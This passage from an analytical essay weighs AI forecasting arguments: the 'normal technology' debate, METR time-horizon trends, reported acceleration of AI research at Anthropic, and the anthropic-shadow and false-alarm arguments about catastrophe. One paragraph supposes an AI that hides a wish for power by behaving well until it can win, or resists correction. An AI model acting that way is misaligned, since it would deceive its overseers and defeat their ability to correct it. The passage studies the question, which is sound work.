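Narayanan and Kapoor's guide similarly criticizes the best-known statistic, that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months. That figure measures how quickly a company can offer a product and how many people are curious about it. A year later, ChatGPT apparently had only about 200 million users. Almost a year after OpenAI added models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day.

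The two camps disagree even about how many doctors already use AI. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% used AI for help with a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The questions and samples differ, and "use" can cover anything from checking a drug's name to choosing a treatment.

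In experiments that Baily and colleagues review, AI made call-centre workers 14% more productive and helped programmers finish a task almost 56% faster. Yet more than 80% of firms using generative AI told the consultancy McKinsey in 2025 that it had no tangible effect on their earnings.

Narayanan's figures for productivity are also small, a rise of between 0.125% and 0.875%. Both ends of that range imply that people get 25% more done in the hours when they use AI. If AI gave the same boost to every working hour in the economy, output per hour would rise by 25%. That would add about 0.7 percentage points to yearly growth if spread over 30 years, which is welcome but hardly revolutionary, and 4.6 points if spread over five. The estimate leaves out anything that future AI might do better, so it illustrates how much speed matters and is not a forecast.

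The labour market gave the technology comparison some support. The journalist Derek Thompson, whose argument Narayanan and Kapoor discuss in their 2026 essay, noted that American unemployment was below 5% and that employment and pay were rising even in some jobs that seemed easy to automate. Radiology is the classic example of such a job. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years. In the World Bank talk, Narayanan cited a projection that radiology would grow for decades. This growth did not seem to depend on any particular skill at which radiologists beat AI, so Narayanan suggested that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks. Still, unemployment is a crude measure, because firms can hire less without dismissing anyone.

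Weak productivity figures at this stage don't separate the two comparisons very well. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that history would lead us to expect a long lag even from a technology that later transforms the economy. Suppose someone starts with even odds between the two views, and thinks that weak figures were 90% likely if AI is normal and 70% likely if it isn't. Seeing those figures should raise their probability that AI is normal from 50% to only 56%.

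National averages may also measure the wrong people. The AI Futures Project thinks the most aggressive adopters will set the pace, above all the AI companies, which face little regulation and know how to use their own products. *AI is Not Normal Technology* reports that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has written about 90% of its own code. Slow adoption by hospitals would not prevent automated research from making AI much more capable. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that improving an AI system's design can't remove obstacles outside the system, such as regulation or the need for real-world testing. They concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves self-improvement.

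### Why slow adoption doesn't show that AI is safe

*AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that slow adoption, which some readers take as reassurance about catastrophe, is evidence about institutions and not about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree. They write in their guide that their economic and safety arguments barely overlap, so a reader can accept one set and reject the other. In the 2026 essay they add that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organizations to adopt anything. The danger from misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers more than defenders.

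The same reasoning applies to loss of control, since a system could be dangerous while only one company was using it. Slow adoption would help mainly by giving people time to notice problems before they had entrusted much to AI. The claim that AI is easy to control needs evidence from AI systems themselves, not from the pace of adoption.

### What would count against each comparison

Narayanan and Kapoor made the testable prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, language models already forecast better than the median member of the public, and the Forecasting Research Institute extrapolates that they will match superforecasters by mid-2027. The evidence on persuasion is less direct. In one experiment, GPT-4 was more persuasive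 than people in most debates when it could personalize its arguments, but a listener gives up very little by changing an opinion.

If those predictions failed, that would weaken their view of human ability more than their view of diffusion. The claim about decades would be seriously weakened if cautious, heavily regulated institutions reorganized themselves around AI within a few years, particularly if AI did much of the reorganizing. Proponents of rapid change expect this because a sufficiently capable system, unlike an electric motor in a factory, could adapt itself to the office using it. The claim about control would be seriously weakened if operators were repeatedly unable to stop or correct systems they had deployed.

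The comparison with new species would be weaker if AI systems became far more capable than people in most fields and still accepted correction for years despite real opportunities to resist. It would also be weaker if researchers could read a system's goals from its internal workings and repeatedly found none that lasted beyond the current task. Good behaviour alone is weaker evidence, because a system that wanted power might behave well until it could win. People who use the comparison need to say in advance how much good behaviour would change their minds, because otherwise no record of safe operation could count against it.

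## Which years of AI progress to extrapolate

Forecasters who distrust comparisons with electricity or mammoths can instead extrapolate AI's own recent progress. That record covers only a few years, but it consists of measurements rather than rough estimates like those of the world's population in 10,000 BC. Forecasters still have to choose which of those years to use, and the choice can change a two-year forecast by a factor of more than twenty.

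### How METR measures progress

The best-known record comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the task time horizon: the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that an AI model completes half the time. An explainer, *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, breaks the measurement into three steps:

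1. Researchers time human experts on a set of tasks, which range from a few seconds to several hours or more.
2. They estimate how an AI model's chance of completing a task depends on the time it takes a person.
3. They find the task length at which that chance is 50%.

Suppose a model completes nearly every ten-minute task, half of the four-hour tasks and hardly any week-long ones. Its time horizon is four hours, although the model itself may finish a four-hour task in minutes. Researchers can also require a higher success rate, such as 80%, which gives a shorter horizon.

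METR first estimated that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 it published a version with more long tasks and found a doubling time of 131 days for the period since 2023. *METR time horizons now 10x year* reports a doubling time of about three months when only the newest models are counted. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the estimate again in November, and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports the new doubling time as 3.6 months.

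In January the longest horizon belonged to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, at 5 hours 20 minutes. If a horizon starts at *H* and doubles every *d* months, after *t* months it is *H* × 2^(*t*/*d*). Two years of growth from Opus 4.5 gives very different results:

| Doubling time | Doublings in two years | Horizon after two years | In 40-hour weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months (models since 2019) | 3.4 | 57 hours | 1.4 |
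| 131 days (models since 2023) | 5.6 | 254 hours | 6 |
| 3.6 months (November update) | 6.7 | 542 hours | 14 |
| 3 months (newest models in January) | 8 | 1,365 hours | 34 |

After ten months, the horizon would have reached 14 hours at the seven-month rate, 27 hours at the 131-day rate and 54 hours at the three-month rate. Faisal reports that recent models in the November update could do tasks that take a person about a working week, or 40 hours. The shorter windows have therefore predicted better so far, although the comparison is loose because METR changed its tasks in between.

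Changing the tasks can affect a forecast as much as changing the years it extrapolates from. On the version of the task set METR used before January, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days and Opus 4.5's horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes. Two more years of growth at that rate would give a horizon of 103 hours, compared with 254 hours on the January version.

### Long windows and short ones

A long window contains more models, so one odd result has less influence on the slope of the trend. But it also averages over periods in which developers built models differently. Since 2024 they have relied much more on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. If that is why progress sped up, data from before 2024 is little help in estimating the current rate.

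A short window avoids this problem but leaves few data points and makes it easy to pick the steepest stretch. The personal blog *AGI Progress Journal* compared Claude Opus 4.6, which had a horizon of 870 minutes, with a model released 56 days earlier, which had a horizon of 394 minutes, and calculated a doubling time of 49 days. Two years at that rate would turn Opus 4.5's horizon into more than 80 years of full-time work. But METR's uncertainty range for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 to 66 hours. The bottom of that range is below the earlier model's 6.6 hours, so the data can hardly rule out that there was no progress between the two models.

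Statistics can help decide whether a trend has really changed. A commenter on *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* pointed out that adding an adjustable number to a line always lets it fit the data at least as well. A bend is therefore evidence of a real change only if it improves the fit by more than chance would.

Knowing what caused the bend would be better evidence, and would also help predict how long the faster growth will last. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggests that reinforcement learning was catching up with the scale of earlier training, which can happen only once. If so, the burst would move the old trend forward by less than a year and then end. *METR time horizons now 10x year* likewise predicted that growth would slow in 2026 and return to doubling every seven months in 2027. The November figure of 3.6 months does not yet show a slowdown.

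### Forecasts that missed in both directions

In 2025 the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt saw fairly strong arguments for very fast progress, which might have brought time horizons (the length of tasks AI can complete) to eight hours by August, but they didn't reach that length. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published that August, Greenblatt (2025) estimated that horizons doubled about every 135 days in 2025, every 185 days in 2024 and every 210 days over the longer record. Progress had sped up, but much less than those arguments implied.

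Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, made the opposite mistake. On January 14, 2026, the longest horizon was about five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised her median forecast to 24 hours in case progress had sped up, and gave a 20% chance of more than about 40. Within weeks, METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, published on March 5, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by December.

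Cotra didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that the tasks behind the original horizons mostly took people eight hours or less, so they could barely distinguish between the strongest models. She was more impressed that Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 longer tasks at least some of the time. The time horizon of a working week that METR reported in November is well above her January median but well below her March guess. She may have given too much weight to the long trend in January and to the latest results in March.

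### OpenAI's pretraining loss

A language model learns to predict text in pretraining, then learns to solve problems and follow instructions in later training, much of which is reinforcement learning. Pretraining loss measures how poorly the model predicts unseen text at the end of pretraining, so lower is better. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models trained since GPT-3.5, measured on a sample of its own code.

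Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. At the new rate, six months bring about as much improvement as three and a half years did before.

Part of that contrast may come from an unusually bad period before the break. In a LessWrong comment in *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then released the results of two years of research at once. If the new rate held for nine months, averaging over those months and the previous two years gives a fall of about 0.06 a year, which is less than three times the old rate rather than seven times.

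Loss also misses much of what makes models useful. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, because nearly all of OpenAI's progress came from later stages of training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had similar losses but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, likewise stresses that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning.

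Two broader indices of capability show no break in 2026 to match the one in loss, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR researchers suggested, only as a hypothesis, that the mismatch arises because models differ in how well they use longer outputs. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the break in loss is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI tested its models on a small amount of text.

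### Faster progress at Anthropic

METR also spent August to October 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores on an index of easily checked tasks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and changing the method gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR judged overall that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times.

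METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, but it had no decisive evidence, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Outsiders therefore can't check much of the reasoning.

The public data also fit a different explanation. After METR's report, the blogger nostalgebraist observed in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread, that OpenAI's progress had roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's did so in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later. A one-time change in method would give no reason to expect another doubling in speed, whereas AI that speeds up its own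 development might keep accelerating.

The choice of models matters here too. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's graph with different subsets of models and finds quite a good fit for a sudden jump with Anthropic's larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the public models alone could show a single jump, but argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out.

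If AI did double the pace of progress, it must have made researchers far more than twice as productive. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons as follows:

1. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more computing power. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve about two to three times as fast to double the overall pace.
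2. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers' work has to increase by the square of that figure, or about four to nine times.
3. Researchers find the easier improvements first, so keeping up the faster pace takes still more work, perhaps ten times as much as without AI.

Cotra says that if this acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

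The AI Futures Project brought its own dates forward, mainly because of METR's report. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimated that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the team's most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. The team focused on when AI researchers would become so good that a company would rather rely on them alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, previously the most bullish of the team, had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. All of them now expected it in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down.

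Their different methods gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because several of the methods use recent data from Anthropic. If Anthropic's acceleration turns out to be temporary, those estimates will all be too early.

### Is task length the right thing to measure?

Disputes over which years to extrapolate are about the slope of the trend. A forecaster can be confident of the slope and still doubt that the horizon tracks the abilities that matter.

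The slope of METR's trend has held up well to one check. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Multiplying every horizon by the same number doesn't change the doubling time, and at 3.6 months per doubling, a 2.3-fold error shifts the date at which AI reaches a given horizon by only about four months. The check couldn't rule out that METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which would bias the slope.

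Multiplying task length by the same factor also doesn't always add the same difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how difficulty for AI rises with the time a task takes humans. Difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes, so going from three minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A window that includes the years when models crossed this easy range may exaggerate how fast they were improving. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more broadly that no existing scale measures AI capability in equal steps. Benchmarks can usually show which model is better, but not by how much, so a steeper line doesn't necessarily mean faster progress.

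Cotra questions whether length still measures difficulty for the longest tasks. A team can usually divide a year-long software project into shorter tasks. Once AI agents can do 80-hour tasks reliably, they might complete much larger projects by dividing the work among themselves, though Cotra doubts this would work perfectly.

The writer and investor Ramez Naam objects that METR's tasks are much tidier than real work. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data on tasks inside OpenAI and Google. Faisal reports that Naam's real-world horizons at 80% reliability were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. The extrapolations were 33 times higher than OpenAI's figure and 41 times higher than Google's.

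A constant 33-fold gap would delay a given real-world horizon by about five doublings, or 18 months at 3.6 months each. But Naam finds that the gap is growing, which would make real-world horizons grow more slowly and lengthen the delay. The data may exaggerate the gap, since some of the companies' tasks may be impossible, an objection Naam discusses. If a quarter were impossible, even a perfect model could complete only 75% and would never reach the 80% threshold, however short the tasks.

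METR's November update supports Naam's general point. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. According to Faisal, METR rated Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 borderline at designing evaluations, while a year earlier every model had been clearly inadequate. There were too few such tasks to estimate a rate of improvement.

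Reinforcement learning suits programming and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three of four measures, all three concentrated in those fields. METR's horizons are a good guide to when AI research will be automated if that depends mainly on writing and testing code, but a much worse one if it depends on choosing which research to pursue.

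### From capability to catastrophe

Even a perfect forecast of AI's abilities would leave out what AI systems will want and whether people can control them. The two camps of 2023, for example, nearly agreed about AI's abilities but disagreed about catastrophe. Lifland and colleagues argue separately that companies are not on track to make superhuman AI researchers safe, which the capability trend does not establish.

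The trend in AI progress affects how much time people have to prepare. Suppose a forecaster gives catastrophe a 10% chance if superhuman AI researchers arrive before 2028 and a 5% chance if they arrive later. If new data raise the chance of early arrival from 20% to 70%, her overall estimate of the risk rises from 6% to 8.5%. If she instead kept her original 20% chance of early arrival but learned that losing control was twice as likely in both cases, her overall estimate would rise to 12%.

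## What humanity's survival and past false alarms show

People who accept that AI is improving quickly may still doubt that it will cause a catastrophe. The past seems to support them, since humanity has survived every danger so far and the many people who predicted its end have all been wrong. How reassuring this is depends on which dangers the record covers and on whether anyone would have been left to record a different outcome.

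### Two hundred thousand years without extinction

The longest record is of natural dangers, which *Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses this record to estimate how high the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes could be. Because the estimate covers all natural causes together, it includes dangers nobody has thought of, which a sum of separate estimates for asteroids, volcanoes and so on might leave out.

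If humanity faces a constant yearly extinction risk *μ*, its chance of surviving *t* years is *e*^(−*μt*). At a risk of 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance of surviving 200,000 years is *e*^(−200,000/87,000), or about 10%. At 1 in 14,000 a year, it is less than one in a million. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore think the true yearly risk is likely below 1 in 87,000 and almost certainly below 1 in 14,000.

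The start date matters here too. A fossil from Morocco suggests that our species may be 315,000 years old, which lowers the first limit to 1 in 137,000. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, lowers it to 1 in 870,000. This tenfold change depends on a choice of reference class, namely whether to count the survival of earlier species such as *Homo erectus* as our own.

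Other evidence fits these limits. Hominin species typically lasted 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. Mass extinctions have happened about once every 30 million years. One recent estimate is that supervolcanoes erupt every 17,000 years, far more often than once every 87,000, but people can evidently survive such eruptions. The most severe eruption of the past two million years happened 74,000 years ago, and communities in South Africa thrived before and after it.

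*Extinction of the human species* points out that, to cause human extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually all humans across a wide range of environments and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves. People would also have to fail to learn about the threat and respond in time. These are good reasons to expect humanity to survive an eruption, but weaker reasons to expect it to survive an opponent that could look for the survivors.

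### The same calculation for newer dangers

Our ancestors' survival limits only the risks that they also faced, and only if those risks have stayed constant or fallen since. For anything newer, the record starts when the danger did. To find how much a record of *n* safe years excludes, we can look for the yearly risk *p* that would have given humanity only a 5% chance of getting through them:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

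Any higher risk would have made survival less likely than 1 in 20. Statisticians call this value of *p* the 95% upper bound.

| Record | Safe years | Upper bound per year | The same risk over a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| The genus *Homo* and natural dangers | 2,000,000 | 0.00015% | 0.015% |
| *Homo sapiens* and natural dangers | 200,000 | 0.0015% | 0.15% |
| Nuclear weapons, since 1945 | 81 | 3.6% | 97.5% |
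| A danger that appeared four years ago | 4 | 53% | Practically 100% |

The bounds for the newer dangers are the highest risks that their safe records can't exclude, not estimates of the risk. The formula uses only the length of the record, so a harmless product, such as an ice cream flavour, that has been on sale for four years also gets an upper bound of 53%. Laplace's rule of succession would turn the same four years into an estimate of 1 in 6, mostly because it starts from even odds.

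Humanity's survival is strong evidence that the risk of extinction from natural dangers is low, because it rules out a constant risk above about 0.15% a century, but it rules out almost no estimate of the risk from nuclear weapons that people seriously hold. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues recall that President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. If the odds were one in three, and one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the risk of extinction that year was 1 in 3,000. Our 200,000 years of survival rule out a constant natural risk that high, but 81 years of survival with nuclear weapons can rule out only annual risks at least about a hundred times higher.

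Humanity's long survival record still helps in judging natural dangers that people have made worse. Someone who thinks that a natural disease has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year has to explain how modern conditions, such as air travel, multiplied the old risk by at least 14, and perhaps 870. This check doesn't work for AI, because AI risk has no natural baseline.

Even the 53% bound may be too low, since it assumes that the danger stayed the same for four years. Companies keep replacing their models with more capable ones, so a safe year with an old model is weak evidence about its successor. The survival record also provides no evidence about the risk of existential catastrophes short of extinction, and many states have collapsed while the species survived.

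### The anthropic shadow

The record of survival is also open to doubt because nobody would be here to calculate humanity's chances if it had died out. This is an observation selection effect, a distortion that arises when some outcomes would leave nobody to observe them. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that this effect leads people to underestimate the risk of the worst disasters. They call the region of history that nobody could have lived to observe the anthropic shadow.

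Their example is a huge volcanic eruption that has a 50% chance of happening in a million years and leaves a 10% chance of human survival. Imagine 1,000 planets like Earth:

- On 500 planets there is no eruption, and all of them still have people.
- On the other 500 there is an eruption, and 50 of them still have people.

Of the 550 planets with people, only 50, or about 9%, have an eruption in their past. The true chance was 50%, or 5.5 times as high. The gap would be larger if eruptions were deadlier. If they always killed everyone, every surviving population would find none in its past, however common they were. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have no confidence in historical estimates of the risk of events that would certainly kill everyone.

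They did not think this applied to every danger. The shadow affects estimates that rest largely on Earth's own record of events that could have destroyed our species or its ancestors, such as asteroid impacts, supervolcanic eruptions and nearby exploding stars. Astronomers can partly avoid it by using other evidence, such as counts of asteroids now in orbit. Popular versions make broader claims. The blog post *we live in the luckiest timeline* applies the idea to the Cold War and argues that people can learn "basically zero" about existential risk from having survived.

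### The case against the shadow

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, the philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024) accepts that survivors tend to find few disasters in their past, but denies that they should therefore raise their estimates of the risk. He argues that people are more likely to be alive if disasters are rare, so their being alive is also evidence that disasters are rare. The two effects cancel, and the frequency in the record needs no correction.

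We can check this by adding a second kind of planet. Suppose 1,000 dangerous planets each have a 50% chance of an eruption, and 1,000 quiet ones each have a 10% chance. The chance of surviving an eruption is still 10%.

| | Dangerous planets | Quiet planets |
|---|---|---|
| No eruption | 500 | 900 |
| Eruption, people survive | 50 | 10 |
| Eruption, nobody survives | 450 | 90 |

If a geologist on one of these planets finds no trace of an eruption, her planet is one of 1,400, of which 500 are dangerous, so the chance that hers is dangerous is 36%. If she does find a trace, her planet is one of 60, of which 50 are dangerous, so the chance is 83%.

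An astronomer watching one of these planets from a safe distance could observe an extinction there. If he sees no eruption, the chance that the planet is dangerous is again 500 in 1,400. If he sees one, the chance is again 500 in 600, or 83%. Eruptions kill everyone on nine in ten of the planets where they occur, whether or not the planet is dangerous, so leaving out the planets with no survivors doesn't change the proportions. Thomas makes this point with Jack, who lives on Earth, and Jill, who lives on Mars. They have the same evidence about Earth's volcanoes, so they should reach the same conclusion, even though only Jill could have found that everyone on Earth was dead.

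Commenters on *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, an online essay on doomsday predictions, had already argued about this. One imagined flipping a biased coin many times, with a blue tile that might turn red whenever the coin landed heads. People whose tile stays blue will have seen fewer heads than average, but they should still estimate the coin's bias by counting heads. Another replied that extinction differs from a red tile because you can't see your own extinction. Jill's case is a good reply, since she can see both outcomes and draws the same conclusion as Jack.

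Thomas explains the mistake with a fishing net. If the net has six-inch holes, catching only large fish is no evidence about whether the pond has small ones. But if you know that somebody designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the size of its holes is evidence that there are no small fish, even though you could never have caught one with it.

Defenders of the shadow can still deny that the geologist's existence is evidence about her planet. She then compares only what people on each kind of planet would find. On dangerous planets, 500 of 550 populations (91%) find no eruption, and on quiet planets 900 of 910 (99%) find none. If she starts from even odds, finding no eruption leaves a 48% chance that her planet is dangerous, rather than the 36% she gets by counting her existence as evidence. The dispute is therefore about whether your own existence counts as evidence, and Thomas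 acknowledges that philosophers disagree about the principles involved. Treating it as evidence seems right when an outsider with the same facts would do so.

### How much the dispute matters

The anthropic shadow makes little difference to estimates of natural extinction risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues corrected for it by supposing that early humans had to wait for some chance development, such as language, before they could study their own past. However long the expected wait, the correction raised the upper limit on the yearly risk by less than a factor of two. If the extinction rate were very high, the few species that survived long enough to study fossils would have reached that point quickly, and would find perhaps a thousand years of history behind them. We find 200,000 years, which is evidence against such a high rate.

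The correction is large only if becoming an observer takes a nearly fixed time, close to the full 200,000 years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider that implausible because some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe. Thomas thinks no correction is necessary. In his view, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues treated the fact that humans became observers as background, when it is part of the evidence that the risk is low.

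A similar gap separates Thomas from Tegmark and Bostrom. Their 2005 paper, *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, considers cosmic disasters that would sterilise whole regions of space. They reasoned that if such disasters were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but Earth formed late. By Thomas's account, this showed with 95% confidence that such disasters happen less than once every 2.5 billion years on average. Using only the time that has passed without one gives 4.5 billion years.

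The size of the anthropic shadow for nuclear war depends on how deadly the war would be. If humanity had a 90% chance of surviving the eruption in the 1,000-planet example, 450 of the 950 surviving planets would have had one, or 47%, which is barely below the true 50%. The claim that surviving the Cold War taught us nothing therefore assumes that a nuclear war would almost certainly have killed everyone. The dispute hardly matters for AI, because there is no long record to correct.

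### The argument from false alarms

The second reassuring argument is about the people who gave the warnings. It usually runs like this:

1. Many people have predicted that the world, or civilisation, was about to end.
2. Every such prediction has been wrong, at least if its date has passed.
3. Warnings about AI are predictions of the same kind.
4. Warnings about AI are therefore probably wrong too.

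Throughout 2026, writers compared fears about AI to earlier predictions of catastrophe. The Irish Times' *AI apocalypse?* (2026) called the end of the world one of humanity's oldest cries. Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, collected failed forecasts by eminent people, including the historian Arnold Toynbee, who thought it apparent that the Second World War was not the peak of an escalating series of wars. In 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau wrote that the world was moving unavoidably towards nuclear war. Recht (2026), in *The Doom Franchise*, compared people who fear AI to earlier doomsday cults, but noted that they use charts and simulations.

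The first two premises are close enough to the truth. The third is a choice of reference class, and the result depends on what the class includes and how someone counts it. If a thousand separate prophets have failed, Laplace's rule gives the next one a 1 in 1,002 chance of being right. If the class is instead warnings about five technological dangers, such as air war, radioactive fallout, overpopulation, exhausted resources and pollution, the same rule gives a warning about a sixth a 1 in 7 chance, or 14%.

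### Prophecies, panics and technical warnings

Religious prophecies make up most of the long list. Their failure is good evidence that people are drawn to the idea of an approaching end, and AI warnings can closely resemble them. In the comments on *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, Ryan Briggs said that claims about AI risk match messianic prophecies in modern, secular form. He also passed on another explanation, that the risk may be real but hard to picture, so people describe it with a story they already know. Unlike a prophecy based on revelation, a warning about AI offers a mechanism that critics can check for faulty steps.

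Panics over new technology are different, because few of them were about the end of the world. *the doomers were right* lists typical fears, such as that television would destroy people's ability to read, that coffee shops would destroy the social order, and that machines would put textile workers out of work. It argues that the people who worried were often right. Weaving machines, for example, did put weavers out of work. The weavers hadn't predicted that society would collapse, so its survival doesn't show that they were wrong.

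The claim that every invention provoked fears of doom is also historically wrong. In Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), Ben Landau-Taylor looked for popular fears that technology would end civilisation and found none during the industrial revolution or in the late nineteenth century, when trains and electric light changed daily life. Some intellectuals worried that coal would run out, but the public took little notice. The first popular fear of this kind came after the First World War, so the record of such fears is about a century long.

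Landau-Taylor still thinks this record should make people suspicious of AI warnings. In the recurring pattern he describes, intellectuals first show, usually correctly, that some process would destroy civilisation if it went far enough. Some of them then claim, on much weaker grounds, that this could happen within a decade or two. Activists and journalists drop the qualifications, and after 20 or 30 years people lose interest. Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968), for example, predicted mass starvation in the 1970s, but food has instead become more abundant.

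This is a reason to ignore how many people believe a warning, but not their arguments. Landau-Taylor agrees that we need to evaluate each prediction on its technical merits. His complaint that forecasters leap from "possible" to "soon" applies only partly to AI, because forecasters now have measurements of how fast AI's abilities are growing, although they have nothing comparable for the step from ability to catastrophe.

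Some technical warnings don't belong on a list of false alarms, because people acted on them. Many old computer programs stored years as two digits and would have treated 2000 as 1900. Programmers spent years correcting them, and little went wrong when 2000 arrived. Companies replaced chlorofluorocarbons, chemicals that damage the ozone layer, after scientists had raised the alarm and governments had agreed to phase them out, though Palladium cites the replacement as an example of industry solving its own problems. A forecaster who counts only disasters that happened will record both warnings as false alarms.

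It is hard to know how many other warnings were of this kind, since nobody saw what would have happened if people had ignored them. Warnings about the effects of nuclear war are conditional in another way, because they describe what would follow a war that hasn't happened. The absence of disaster therefore hasn't tested them. Scientists have tested some of the assumptions behind nuclear winter, the theory that smoke from burning cities would block sunlight for years. Landau-Taylor notes that smoke from Canadian wildfires in 2017 left the stratosphere faster than the models predicted. That finding is better evidence against the theory than humanity's survival is.

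### Why the record holds no correct extinction warning

*Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* argues that the failure of past extinction warnings should comfort nobody. Even if half of all such warnings were correct, anyone alive to check would find that every past warning had failed, because the first correct one would have left nobody to check. They would find the same if no warning were ever correct. The paper adds that doomsday preachers may, for all we know, be good at predicting extinction.

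That last remark goes too far if Thomas is right. If each of ten independent warnings had had an even chance of coming true, humanity would have had less than one chance in a thousand of surviving them all. We can therefore infer that most past warnings described dangers much smaller than that. This inference extends to AI only if whatever misled the earlier forecasters is also misleading people now, and we can't establish that from the record of failed warnings.

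Nobody would survive to record a correct prediction of human extinction, but that doesn't support the next warning either. It is true of every such prediction, including those with no evidence behind them.

A long run of false alarms discredits confident forecasters of catastrophe far more than people who warn of a small risk. If ten forecasters each gave a different catastrophe a 10% chance, it would not be surprising if none of the ten happened, since the probability of that is 0.9^10, or 35%. If they had each given a 90% chance, the probability would be one in ten billion. Landau-Taylor complains, with some justification, that giving such low probabilities makes careful forecasters almost impossible to prove wrong.

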